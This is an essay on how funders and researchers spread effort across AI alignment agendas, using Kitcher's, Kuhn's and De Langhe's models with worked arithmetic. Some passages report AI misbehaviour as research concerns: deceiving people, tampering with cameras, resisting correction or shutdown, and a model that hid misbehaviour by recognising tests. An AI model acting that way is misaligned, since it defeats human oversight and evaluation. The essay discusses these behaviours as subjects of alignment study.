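# Two ways to spread research bets in AI alignment: funders who hedge on purpose and researchers who judge differently

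## What the two kinds of spread are and how each can fail

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values. Researchers study how to train, check and design these systems so that they do what people want even when they become very capable. No method is generally trusted yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes current techniques for managing AI risk as improving but insufficient.

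The field of AI alignment can put all its effort into the approach that looks best or spread it over several. A funder can spread it deliberately, by dividing its money among approaches in case its favourite is wrong. Effort can also spread without a plan, because researchers weigh the same considerations differently and so choose different work.

### Agendas that rest on different assumptions

An alignment agenda is a line of research that aims to make AI systems do what people intend, with its own methods and its own view of the problem. An agenda is more than a technique. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, defines a research programme by its goals, assumptions and trade-offs, and treats methods as tools that several programmes can share. Four agendas show how far apart the assumptions lie:

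- Interpretability: researchers look inside a trained neural network for the patterns that produce its behaviour, which helps only if dangerous behaviour leaves a stable trace there.
- Scalable oversight: researchers look for ways to supervise work that people cannot judge directly, for example by having two AI systems debate before a human judge, on the assumption that truth is easier to argue for than falsehood.
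- Agent foundations: researchers try to define notions such as agency and optimisation mathematically, in the hope that the definitions will still hold for systems far beyond today's.
- Scientist AI: researchers try to build a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals, on the assumption that most of the danger comes from goals.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, analyse the assumptions behind interpretability, debate and Scientist AI. Agent foundations has an entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual catalogue of the field. The assumptions behind any one of these approaches could be false while those behind the others hold. If dangerous behaviour leaves no stable trace inside a network, interpretability will struggle to detect it, but debate could still work because the judge does not rely on that trace.

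Researchers disagree about the goal of alignment as well as how to reach it. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find three meanings of "alignment" in the technical literature: that a system reliably does the task its developers intend, that it does not worsen harmful social trends, and that it does not pursue goals of its own against human interests. Work that helps with one can hurt another. For example, someone worried about misinformation will welcome a model that makes up fewer facts, but someone worried about an AI takeover may object because the same change makes a possibly hostile system more competent. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, goes further and denies that human values supply any single, stable target, since they conflict between people and change over time. Even without this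 stronger claim, dividing a budget among agendas is difficult because some pursue the same goal by different methods and others pursue different goals.

### Why back an approach that is probably wrong

*A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) introduces an argument by the philosopher Philip Kitcher with an example. Suppose there are two incompatible theories of the structure of DNA, one with a 70 per cent chance of success and the other with 30. If every scientist chooses to work on the likelier theory, the community runs a 30 per cent risk of never finding the structure, even though no individual has reasoned badly.

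Unlike in the DNA case, several alignment agendas can succeed together, and developers can then use the results in layers. Dung and Mai compare a single safety technique that fails one time in a hundred, which leaves a 1 per cent risk, with ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the ten fail independently, and harm occurs only when all of them fail at once, the risk drops to one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the risk is 10 per cent, the same as with only one of them. Real techniques lie somewhere between. Dung and Mai compared seven and tentatively found that many ways of failing are common to several of them, so nobody should expect a risk close to one in ten billion. They add that having several methods can help even without layering, because a method that developers have no use for today may be the one they need when conditions change, for instance if systems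 trained in the present way begin to resist being shut down.

Backing an approach doesn't require believing in it, so it is coherent to back approaches that contradict each other. *Scientific Promise* (Fischer, 2026) traces this point to the philosopher Larry Laudan, who in 1977 distinguished accepting a theory, which is treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which is working on it. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren first proposed that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, most research favoured stomach acid as the cause. Their theory was worth pursuing but not yet worth accepting. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) borrows a description of pursuit as stating an idea precisely, relating it to other ideas, applying it to new areas and testing its consequences. None of this requires thinking the idea is true, or even probable.

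Fischer notes that what is worth pursuing can also differ between a community and one of its members, because each member has particular training and equipment. Researchers who agree on each agenda's odds of success could therefore still have good reason to work on different ones.

A researcher who gives agent foundations a 20 per cent chance of success can rationally work on it, but that doesn't give them a reason to, and they will probably work on something else. For anyone to pursue such an unlikely agenda, either a funder has to pay for it or a researcher has to think it is the best one.

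### Ten researchers and one funder

In a simplified example, a field has ten researchers, one funder and three agendas: interpretability, scalable oversight and agent foundations. Exactly one of the three will work, and the funder puts their chances at 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

Under deliberate hedging, the funder favours one approach but divides its money among several in case that one is wrong. It offers five salaries for interpretability, three for oversight and two for agent foundations. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), does something similar on a larger scale. It calls this worldview diversification, which means putting significant money behind each of several plausible views about how to do good.

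Under emergent spread, the funder pays ten salaries and lets the researchers choose their work. They judge the agendas by epistemic values, which are standards such as accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (an approach's power to open up new work). These standards can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* gives the example of fitting a curve to data, where a complicated curve matches the points more closely than a simple one. The data don't determine how much accuracy a gain in simplicity is worth. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn stressed that scientists who hold the same values still rank and apply them differently. So five of the ten researchers, who prize accurate experiments, might choose interpretability, three might choose oversight for its likely usefulness, and two who care most about scope might choose agent foundations.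 These differences in how researchers score the same approach on the same evidence are called evaluative diversity.

A hedge and an emergent spread can look the same on a payroll, with the same people paid to do the same work, but they change in different ways. A funder who loses faith in agent foundations can change a hedge at the next round of grants, while an emergent spread changes only as individual researchers change their minds.

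Is five, three and two better than ten on the favourite? That depends on how much each extra person adds. Kitcher described the returns to labour with two functions, and *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* reproduces both. Read as a chance of success, the simpler one is

*p* × (1 − e^(−*kn*))

where *p* is the chance that the agenda is the right one, *n* is the number of people working on it, and *k* measures how much each of them contributes. Let *k* be 0.5, so that a handful of people can get most of the way. Then ten researchers on interpretability give the field a 50 per cent chance of success, and the split gives it 82 per cent. Now let *k* be 0.05, so that each person makes only a small difference. Ten on interpretability give about 20 per cent, and the split gives 17. Spreading people out pays when a small team can work an agenda out, and it can cost something when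 the work takes a crowd. Nobody knows the value of *k* for any alignment agenda, and it surely differs between them.

Each mechanism can also fail in its own way. A funder who hedges still leaves out any agenda they have never heard of or have dismissed, however carefully they divide the budget. Emergent spread can fail in two ways, both of which *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* finds in earlier models. If a theory becomes more rewarding as more people join it, because colleagues build tools and refine the problems, the community tends to lock in to one theory, possibly an inferior one. If the rewards go to whoever is first with something new, and anyone may start a theory, everyone has reason to start their own and nobody builds on existing ones.

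The paper then simulates both forces. The value of contributing to a theory rises with the number of people now working on it and falls with the number of contributions already made. All the simulated scientists begin on the same theory. Theories then go through a recurring cycle in which they gain followers, offer less and less to contribute, and are replaced by new ones, so the scientists neither stay on one theory nor scatter permanently. This is encouraging for emergent spread, but it depends on scientists being able to start something new whenever contributing to the old theory has little value. They cannot do this where every salary depends on a grant for an agenda that a funder already recognises.

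### Money is not labour

A funder spreads money across research bets, but the field's protection comes from spreading the work. In the invented field, either one can be spread out while the other is concentrated.

If the funder offers its five, three and two salaries, but nine of the ten researchers trained in interpretability and think little of the other two agendas, some posts will stay empty. Others will go to people who continue their old projects and describe them as oversight. The grant list will still include three agendas, but nearly all the work will belong to one. If instead the researchers would have divided themselves among all three agendas, but the funder pays only for interpretability, the other five will retrain, leave, or work on their preferred agenda in their spare time. Their judgements will stay as diverse as before for a while, but that diversity will lead to very little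 research.

Money and labour can go to the same research areas in different proportions. Experiments on large models use expensive computers and agent foundations research mostly does not, so the same budget can pay for far fewer people in the first area than in the second.

The real field has more than one funder, which widens the gap. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense" work on adjusting models through their outputs. These are mainly the training teams inside AI companies, and most of the industry funds them. The review lists 44 outputs for the year in sparse coding, an interpretability technique that breaks a network's activity into separate features, compared with ten for agent foundations, six for debate and two for Scientist AI. These figures are rough, since the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry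 and a count of papers is a poor measure of effort. Still, a philanthropic funder could divide its grants evenly among the small agendas and barely change where most people in the field work.

### Three dangers

Correlated errors are mistakes that many people or projects make together because of a shared cause. If teams in all three agendas handed their analysis to the same AI model, they could all inherit its errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research by AI agents is likely to look compelling while containing undetected systematic errors. Correlated errors can raise Dung and Mai's figure from one in ten billion back to one in ten.

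Funder capture is a field's drift toward the results or topics its funders prefer, with or without pressure on individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research that favoured the interests of the tobacco companies, food manufacturers and drug firms that sponsored it. Influence over topics is usually more respectable, since almost everyone accepts that funders help choose which problems scientists study, and society gets answers to urgent questions that way. But topics matter as much as results when the goal is to keep several research agendas going. Even if every researcher reported every finding honestly, the spread could disappear because funders favoured one kind of question.

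Concentration is the degree to which a field's money comes from a few sources. In the Soviet Union, the state paid for science and backed Trofim Lysenko's denial of genetics, so biologists who disagreed had no other funder. Concentration can do harm even when the funder has good judgment. If the invented field's only funder goes bankrupt, all three agendas lose their staff at once, however wisely the funder divided the money and however independently the researchers chose their agendas. One source can also fund many parts of a field without state control. Coefficient Giving, for example, pays for alignment research and also paid for the *Shallow review*'s catalogue of it.

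A field can combine deliberate hedging with emergent spread. The funder could reserve four of its ten salaries for agendas that it thinks researchers neglect, and let the other six people work on whatever they judge best. It should reserve more than four if the greater risk is that the researchers all follow a fashion, and fewer if the greater risk is that it has drawn up the wrong list.

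## The case for leaving the spread to researchers who weigh criteria differently

Thomas Kuhn made the best-known case for relying on emergent spread. He doubted that science could survive if all scientists judged alike.

### Kuhn's argument

Kuhn introduced the argument in 1970, in a postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, and developed it in the 1977 essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*. The argument starts from five epistemic values, from accuracy to fruitfulness, which Kuhn treats as scientists' shared basis for choosing between theories. He agreed with the traditional view that these values play a vital role when scientists choose between an established theory and a new rival.

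But researchers who share these values can still choose different theories. Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy needed fewer circles than Ptolemy's to explain the rough pattern of the planets' movements. It didn't make their positions easier to calculate, though, and it contradicted the physics of the time, which relied on a stationary Earth to explain why stones fall as they do. An astronomer could reasonably side with Copernicus if he cared most about a simple overall picture, or stay with Ptolemy if he cared most about consistency with accepted physics.

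Kuhn thought science depended on such reasonable disagreement. Most new theories turn out to be wrong, and if every scientist took up each one, nobody would stay with an old theory long enough to find out what it could still do. But if they all waited for good evidence before working on a new theory, nobody would produce that evidence. When scientists weigh the criteria differently, a few take the risk early while most carry on with the established theory.

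D'Agostino (2005), in *Kuhn's Risk-Spreading Argument and the Organization of Scientific Communities*, calls this one of Kuhn's profoundest arguments and regrets its neglect. His reconstruction depends on the difference between rules and values. A rule such as "switch to the new theory once it is 10 per cent more accurate than the old one" gives everyone with the same evidence the same answer at the same moment. Lowering the threshold makes the whole community chase novelties, and raising it makes the whole community ignore them, but no threshold leads some scientists to switch and others to stay. A value such as accuracy can, because it influences a choice without dictating it. In Kuhn's words, "individual variability in the application of shared values may serve functions essential to science." Because scientists share these values, they can still argue with each other and recognise each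 other's successes, which they could hardly do if each had a private list of values.

### How weights divide a field

A small example shows how this could work in alignment. Suppose researchers judge agendas on only two criteria: whether they can test the work now, and whether it bears on far more capable systems. Agenda A, which experiments on existing models, scores 0.8 on testability and 0.4 on its bearing on future systems. Agenda B, which is more theoretical, scores 0.5 and 0.9. Everyone agrees on these scores. A researcher who puts a weight *w* on testability, and the remaining 1 − *w* on future systems, gets these totals:

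A: 0.8*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*) = 0.4 + 0.4*w*

B: 0.5*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*) = 0.9 − 0.4*w*

A scores higher than B only if *w* is above 0.625. If the researchers' weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 37.5 per cent of them choose A and the rest choose B. Nobody has to plan this split or work on an agenda they think is second best.

If all the weights lie between 0.3 and 0.6, nobody chooses A, even though some researchers care twice as much about testability as others. If the weights range evenly from 0.6 to 0.65, the researchers barely disagree, yet half of them choose A. The size of the disagreement matters less than whether the weights fall on both sides of the point where the choice flips, which is partly luck. Kitcher's objection that an unplanned spread need not be a good one applies here, because nothing in the arithmetic makes 37.5 per cent the right share for A.

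The example also shows how a field can come to agree while its members still weigh criteria differently, which is the other half of D'Agostino's reconstruction. Suppose the people working on B find better ways to test it, and its testability score rises from 0.5 to 0.65. Only researchers with a weight above about 0.77 now prefer A, which is 23 per cent of the group whose weights range evenly from 0 to 1. If B's score reaches 0.8, B is at least as good as A on both criteria and nobody has a reason to prefer A. Nobody's weights have changed, so the same people can split again over the next pair of rivals. Where all the weights lie between 0.3 and 0.6, the field agrees on B before B has improved at all.

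In 1996 the philosopher Alexander Rueger proposed a different source of spread, the cognitive risk that scientists take when they choose a theory that may fail. If everyone agrees that one project has a 90 per cent chance of a result worth 1 and another has a 20 per cent chance of a result worth 5, the second is slightly better on average, at 1.0 against 0.9, but a cautious researcher can still reasonably prefer the first. Rueger thought that cognitive risk could explain why it can be rational to work on a new theory that doesn't yet meet the usual standards, and how a community gets variety when each member does what is rational. Kuhn and Kitcher had both taken these puzzles to show how much the scientific community matters to knowledge.

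If Rueger is right, researchers in a field could keep pursuing different approaches even if they all came to weigh every criterion the same way, as long as some were bolder than others. This diversity may be fragile, because someone whose next salary depends on this year's results has a reason to be cautious, whatever their temperament.

### Polanyi's case against a planner

Kuhn's argument explains why researchers might spread out, but it leaves open whether a well-informed planner could do better. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argues that a planner could not. He asks how a group of helpers could finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as quickly as possible. If each takes an equal share of the pieces and works alone, hardly any pieces will fit together. They do better working in sight of each other, because each can watch for openings the others create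 and act on them at once. If one person directs every move, Polanyi argues, the group becomes no more effective than that person.

Polanyi thought that scientists already work like helpers around one table, reading each other's results and each picking a problem that is neither too hard nor too easy for them. Nobody understands more than a tiny part of science well enough to direct it, and Polanyi included himself in this. In January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme what technical uses the theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, and the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later.

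This is a strong argument against directing researchers' daily work but a weaker one for diversity, because Polanyi expected scientists to judge by much the same standards. He lists plausibility, scientific value (a mixture of accuracy, systematic importance and the interest of the subject) and originality. Plausibility and scientific value push people to conform, while originality rewards dissent. Each scientist can judge only their own and neighbouring fields, but Polanyi thought that these overlaps would make standards uniform from astronomy to medicine. The pressure to conform can be severe. When Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published experiments in 1947 that seemed to show hydrogen atoms releasing impossibly large energies, other physicists ignored them even though they couldn't find a fault in them, and Polanyi believed that they missed nothing by doing so.

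He also wanted grants to follow scientific opinion, with money going to the most promising scientists and subjects. He didn't mind whether the money came from a few sources or many, as long as they all followed it. He accepted that scientific opinion would sometimes suppress original work for a time. An alignment funder who followed his advice would give the most money to whatever researchers already admired most, and could turn a modest majority into a large one.

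Progress in alignment is also harder to judge than progress on a jigsaw, where everyone at the table can see when a piece fits. Alignment researchers often can't tell whether a method works, especially one meant for systems that don't exist yet, and they don't all agree on what a solution should look like.

### Do alignment researchers weigh criteria differently?

Several alignment researchers have published accounts of how they choose their work, and their criteria do differ.

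In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, judges a proposal by its worst case. He wants a training method that avoids "egregious misalignment", meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He rejects a method if he can tell a plausible story in which it fails, even if the failure might never happen. Training an AI on human ratings of its predicted results fails this test because a capable AI could tamper with the cameras that people rely on and show them a convincing fiction. Christiano likes the standard partly because it is fast, since thinking of one way for a method to fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice. He gave himself a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding a method that survives. He also thought there was about an even chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and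 only experiments would matter, so he wanted others to pursue applied work at the same time.

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute judges plans by whether they address one problem. He expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behaviour does not, and he thinks most plans assume this problem away. One of them is Christiano's project on eliciting latent knowledge, in which developers train a second system to report what the main system knows, so that they can catch deception early. Soares objects that the main system's concepts could quickly become unreadable to the second one. He thinks better of John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds might share a common format for concepts. He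 doubts that it will succeed but applauds it for aiming at the right problem. A researcher who gave more weight to the chance of a useful result could easily rank Christiano's project higher. Soares warns that he may have misdescribed the plans, and he endorses work on other real problems, so his criterion determines what he thinks the field neglects more than what he thinks anyone should be allowed to do.

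A dispute over interpretability in December 2025 resembles the invented choice between A and B. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team now tries the simplest method first, and it wants problems that bear directly on safety, work that produces useful results within about ten years, and progress it can measure on "proxy tasks", tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used an example from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent, but only because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive an internal pattern linked to that recognition.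 When they subtracted the pattern, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Sparse autoencoders, a tool the field had worked on for years, did no better.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) replied with the opposite weighting. He works at OpenAI but was giving his personal opinion. He wants knowledge that will still apply when AI systems look very different from today's, and he compares the pragmatic approach to fixing software by changing settings until it runs again. He cares about measurement too, but he measures how completely researchers can explain a behaviour from a model's inner workings. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen of a model's attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. With newer models built to be easier to read, Gao's team explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels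 and neurons. He concedes that full understanding may be impossible, but he thinks the potential benefit justifies the bet.

Both sides accept that current techniques fall far short of full understanding, and both want good feedback, yet they choose different work, as Kuhn's argument predicts. But the evidence is limited. A handful of essays can't show how researchers across the field weigh the criteria, and people who write about their methods may have more distinctive views than people who don't. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* offers only a rough headcount, estimating 30 to 60 full-time equivalents on pragmatic interpretability. The DeepMind team also changed direction together, and when colleagues do this, a field has fewer independent judgements than it has researchers.

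Some of these differences are about facts as well as how to weigh criteria. Soares would presumably care less about the sharp left turn if he didn't expect one, and DeepMind's team values quick results partly because it thinks very capable AI could arrive within two to five years. New evidence could settle such questions, and the spread should then shrink, but it could also shrink too early. Google DeepMind calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" but wants to judge it, like everything else, by its results on tasks. If every interpretability researcher adopted that test, the field would have something close to the common rule that Kuhn warned about.

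### A simulation of researchers with different standards

In *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?*, Michelini and Osorio (2025) built a computer model to test whether researchers with different standards can help each other or end up searching alone. Each research approach in the model is a string of yes-or-no design choices. The baseline version has ten choices, so there are 1,024 possible approaches. An approach's score is the average of the scores of its choices, and each choice's score also depends on five of the other choices. As a result, a researcher can reach an approach that no single change would improve, even though a much better one exists.

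The new feature is that researchers can score the same approach differently. Each part has a probability *d*, the diversity coefficient, of being controversial in each combination that affects its score. If it is controversial, the model draws between two and five possible scores and assigns each researcher one of them at random. Otherwise, all researchers give it the same score. Michelini and Osorio doubt that *d* goes much above 0.7 in real communities, since scientists usually share some core standards.

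The baseline community has 30 researchers, each starting from a random approach. In every round, each researcher changes one design choice and keeps the change if it scores better by their own standards. They then look at what their contacts share and switch if they prefer it. Under "partial sharing", researchers share only the approach they currently use. Under "total sharing", they also share the one they have just tried, even if they rejected it. Either everyone is in contact with everyone else, or each researcher is in contact only with their neighbours in a ring. Michelini and Osorio ran each combination of settings 500 times for 150 rounds each, by which point researchers had usually stopped switching.

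When everyone has the same standards, too much communication does harm because the whole community quickly adopts the best approach found so far and stays with it. The ring does better in the long run because results spread slowly and people explore more before they agree. Sharing rejected approaches makes almost no difference, since what one researcher rejects the others would reject too.

When researchers have different standards, nearly all of this reverses. They try more approaches and settle on a wider range of them, so the danger shifts from crowding to losing useful discoveries. Suppose one researcher tries an approach and drops it because she dislikes it, though a colleague with other standards would have loved it. Under partial sharing, the colleague never hears of it. Under total sharing in a ring, the colleague may still miss it if the person between them also dislikes it and doesn't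 pass it on. Michelini and Osorio call it "proxy serendipity" when one person benefits from a discovery that another didn't want.

When everyone could talk to everyone and shared rejected approaches, diverse communities beat even the ring of like-minded researchers once *d* reached about 0.3. That threshold depends on the settings, since at *d* = 0.3 the diverse communities won if each controversial part could have up to ten possible scores but lost if it could have only two. Diverse communities also depended less on where they started, and harder problems hurt them less. But for roughly the first 30 to 40 rounds, communities with a single standard did much better. Rounds don't translate into years, so this doesn't show whether alignment has enough time, but the delay is a serious concern for anyone who expects very capable AI soon.

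The history of photosynthesis research shows that scientists can learn from each other in this way. Justus von Liebig developed a model of photosynthesis in 1843 because he wanted better crops, and Adolf Baeyer proposed another in 1870 because he wanted to explain the role of formaldehyde. Later scientists with different aims used parts of earlier models in their own.

The main result depends heavily on what counts as success. Michelini and Osorio score each researcher by that researcher's own standards and average the scores, so a community succeeds when its members are satisfied with what they have found. They also tried picking one researcher at random and scoring everyone by that person's standards, as if those were the only correct ones. On this measure, diverse communities never beat uniform ones and did worse as their diversity increased, though open communication and total sharing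 still helped them.

In alignment, it makes some sense to judge researchers by their own goals when those goals differ, as with reducing misinformation and preventing an AI takeover. But whether an AI system escapes human control doesn't depend on how satisfied its designers are with their methods. The single standard is a more accurate measure of that outcome, and results measured that way don't support the claim that diversity raises average performance.

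It doesn't refute Kuhn, however, because an average is the wrong measure of a hedge. If nine researchers fail and the tenth finds a method that everyone can use, their average score may be poor, but the field has what it needs. Kuhn's argument is about the chance that someone is working on the right theory before the evidence is in. The extra exploration in diverse communities should raise that chance, although we can't tell from an average by how much.

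Michelini and Osorio conclude that funding research with diverse goals can be the best strategy, but only if researchers also have a reason to share everything they try. In practice they have little reason to, since scientists rarely get credit for reporting what didn't work. Explaining failed work to people with other standards also takes effort, which their model leaves out. Google DeepMind is a welcome exception, having published an account of its disappointing work on sparse autoencoders. The team still found them useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model, a detail that someone with different aims might want.

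### Norton's objection: are the criteria any good?

The philosopher of science John Norton objects to Kuhn calling the criteria "values". Two people can hold conflicting values without either being mistaken, but if they disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong. In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, Norton argues that the label therefore implies that scientists choose their criteria freely, which he thinks is false. Consistency, for example, is more than a matter of taste, because an inconsistent theory can't be true. Norton compares Kuhn's scientists with the followers of a cult, who can also share a stable set of values and argue passionately over how to apply them. Kuhn's account fits the cult just as well, and it doesn't explain why scientific criteria lead people towards the truth.

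Spreading research bets is worthwhile only if the criteria behind the spread tend to keep good options in. Members of a cult could divide themselves evenly among twenty doctrines and gain no protection if all twenty were false.

Kuhn's side can grant most of this and keep the argument about risk, which requires people to weigh the criteria differently but not to choose them freely. Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, agrees with Norton that Kuhn's values lack a proper grounding, and supplies one by treating the norms of science as reliable means of reaching the truth. Yet he finds that scientists must still use judgement to decide which norms are relevant and how much each one counts. In the earlier example, testability and a bearing on future systems could both be sound guides to what will work, and researchers could still reasonably weight testability at 0.5 or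 at 0.7.

With that reply, the argument holds in sciences whose criteria have a good record, but alignment has a much shorter record. Nobody yet knows how well success on today's models predicts success on far more capable ones. Google DeepMind warns about this gap, pointing out that a lie detector that catches only a model's explicit admissions could score very well on a benchmark and miss real strategic deception. If a criterion that everybody uses turns out to be a poor guide, differences in how heavily people weigh it offer only limited protection.

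### De Langhe's objection: when popularity is a reason to join

Kitcher and others had argued that competition would spread scientists across theories without anyone planning it, because scientists want credit for being first and so avoid crowded theories. De Langhe and Greiff (2010), in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, object that this works only if everyone accepts the same standards for which problems matter and what counts as solving one. When groups hold different standards, scientists compete for credit within their own group but all benefit when it grows, because a larger group makes its problems seem more important and offers more recognition, funding and jobs. Switching groups also means learning new techniques and getting to know new people. De Langhe and Greiff compare this to the contest between VHS and Betamax, in which each new user gave the next one a reason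 to choose the same video format.

In their model, 1,000 scientists choose among five such groups. Each scientist adds up two things for every group:

appeal = own preference + *c* × the group's share of past work

Preferences vary at random between 0 and 1, and *c* measures how much scientists care about a group's size. At *c* = 0, the five groups stay roughly equal. As *c* rises, one group pulls ahead, and nobody can predict which. Once *c* reaches 1, that group eventually takes everyone. Nobody leaves, because its size alone then counts for as much as the strongest possible preference for a rival. In another version, scientists grow more attached to a group the longer they work in it. This delays the takeover from an average of 66 rounds to about 390 or more, but doesn't prevent it.

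To reproduce the effect with agendas A and B, suppose the researchers' weights again range evenly from 0 to 1, and each researcher adds a bonus to an agenda's score equal to 0.2 times that agenda's share of the field. A starts with 37.5 per cent of the researchers and shrinks to 25 per cent. If the bonus is 0.3 times the share, A loses researchers in every round until they all work on B, even though their weights are as diverse as they were at the start.

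Kuhn can answer this better than Polanyi or Kitcher, because he never assumed that scientists all apply one standard in the same way, and he didn't rely on competition for credit to keep them spread out. In one version of their model, De Langhe and Greiff let scientists retire, and newcomers tend to start in the larger groups, as students start where their teachers work. When *c* is below 1 in this version, one group becomes dominant for a while, then declines, and another takes its place, a pattern Kuhn would have recognised. At *c* = 0.75, the leading group in one run peaked at just over 40 per cent of the scientists. De Langhe's later model, *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor*, produces a similar cycle.

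So emergent spread can survive when researchers use several different standards and give their own judgement enough weight against the pull of the crowd. Nobody has measured that pull in alignment. Shared tools, mentors and job openings probably strengthen it, and training under the same few mentors can also give people the same blind spots. DeepMind's team cut back on sparse autoencoders because of its own results, while other researchers kept publishing about them. This suggests that some people will leave a popular line of work when they doubt it. If other groups now drop ambitious interpretability mainly because DeepMind did, that would suggest they are following others rather than their own judgement.

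## The case for a funder who hedges on purpose

Researchers with different standards may spread out across approaches on their own, but nothing ensures that they do so in useful proportions. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how a planner would divide the same researchers among them. His argument is the natural starting point for defending deliberate hedging, because it applies even when all researchers in a field share one standard and apply it correctly.

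### How good judgement can fail a whole field

In the early 1770s almost every European chemist believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry had replaced that theory. Kitcher imagines a moment in 1787 when the evidence makes phlogiston 51 per cent likely and the new chemistry 49 per cent. At noon Lavoisier performs an experiment, and the two figures swap. If all chemists follow the evidence, they all work on phlogiston until they hear the result, then all switch to the new chemistry. As in the DNA example, no individual has made a mistake. But the community has always ignored a theory almost as likely to be true as the one it pursued, and anybody in charge would have wanted some chemists to switch later.

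Kuhn would reply that real scientists weigh the evidence differently and so don't all move at once. Kitcher takes no side on that, but he argues that a field with differing standards can still divide itself badly. In the 1920s and 1930s, most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents drift, because calculations seemed to show that the necessary forces were impossibly large. A small minority, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on the theory, which geologists later accepted. If drift was then as reasonable a theory as its rival, many more geologists should have been working on it. If the calculations instead made drift implausible, a small minority may have been about the right size, but it existed because its members were judging the evidence badly.

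Kitcher thinks Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it doesn't solve the problem, because someone who wants to end up with true beliefs will normally pursue the theory they think is most likely to be true. Working on the inferior theory is rational only if they take into account what everyone else is doing.

### Dividing a hundred researchers

Kitcher turns this into a calculation. Some chemists want to find the structure of a molecule, and they can use either of two methods. For the chance that *n* people deliver the answer by one method, he uses the function from the earlier example of ten researchers:

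*p*(*n*) = *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*))

The *p* on the right is the method's chance of success with unlimited labour, *k* again measures what each worker adds, and e is the constant 2.718. The first few workers raise the chance most, and no number of workers can raise it above *p*.

A planner has *N* workers, and puts *n* of them on method I and the rest on method II. The best split is the one at which an extra worker would add the same amount to either method:

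*p*₁e^(−*kn*) = *p*₂e^(−*k*(*N* − *n*))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two methods' chances with unlimited labour. Taking natural logarithms (ln) of both sides and rearranging gives Kitcher's optimum:

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

Suppose there are 100 researchers, *k* is 0.02, and the two methods' chances are 0.6 and 0.3. The formula puts about 67 people on method I and the other 33 on method II, even though method I is twice as promising. The table compares this split with four others, including the 37.5 to 62.5 split that came about by accident when researchers' weights ranged evenly from 0 to 1.

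| Researchers on method I and method II | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Best split, about 67 and 33 | 0.588 |
| Accidental split, 37.5 and 62.5 | 0.531 |
| Everyone on the better method | 0.519 |
| Best split with the methods confused, about 33 and 67 | 0.510 |
| Everyone on the worse method | 0.259 |

The planner does about seven percentage points better than a field that puts all 100 people on the better method. The accidental split does only one point better, even though it puts most people on the worse method. Any split that keeps between 35 and 99 people on the better method improves on keeping all 100 there.

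The strongest argument for hedging is that it limits the damage when a funder misjudges which method is better. A funder who ranks the two methods wrongly but hedges does almost as well as one who bets everything on the right method. Betting everything on the wrong method halves the chance of success. If the funder has no idea which method is better, an even split gives a 0.569 chance of success. The 67 to 33 split is better than an even one only if the funder is at least 76 per cent likely to have ranked the methods correctly.

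These figures depend on the inputs. With 34 researchers or fewer, the planner should put everyone on the better method, since so few people can't exhaust its easy gains. The planner should also do this with 100 researchers if one method is more than about 7.4 times as promising as the other. Kitcher also assumes that everyone knows these chances and that all researchers are equally capable.

His assumption that the two methods cannot both succeed matters more than he suggests. He makes it to simplify the algebra and expects similar conclusions without it. But if the methods succeed or fail independently, some of the hedge's successes duplicate each other. The best split is then about 81 to 19, which gives 0.530, barely more than putting everyone on the favourite. The accidental split falls to 0.463, well below either. Since several alignment agendas could succeed together, a funder shouldn't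 expect the full seven-point gain, although a second success could still add something if developers used both methods together.

Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass, where progress is slow at first, speeds up once enough people have joined and then levels off. Suppose either method needs 30 people to reach its full chance of success. By his formula, ten people reach only about a quarter of that chance, and one person reaches almost none of it. A planner with 100 people can fully staff both methods and reach a 90 per cent chance of success. A planner who spreads them in ones and twos over dozens of methods will achieve very little, even though the grant list looks diverse.

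### Ambition as a substitute for a planner

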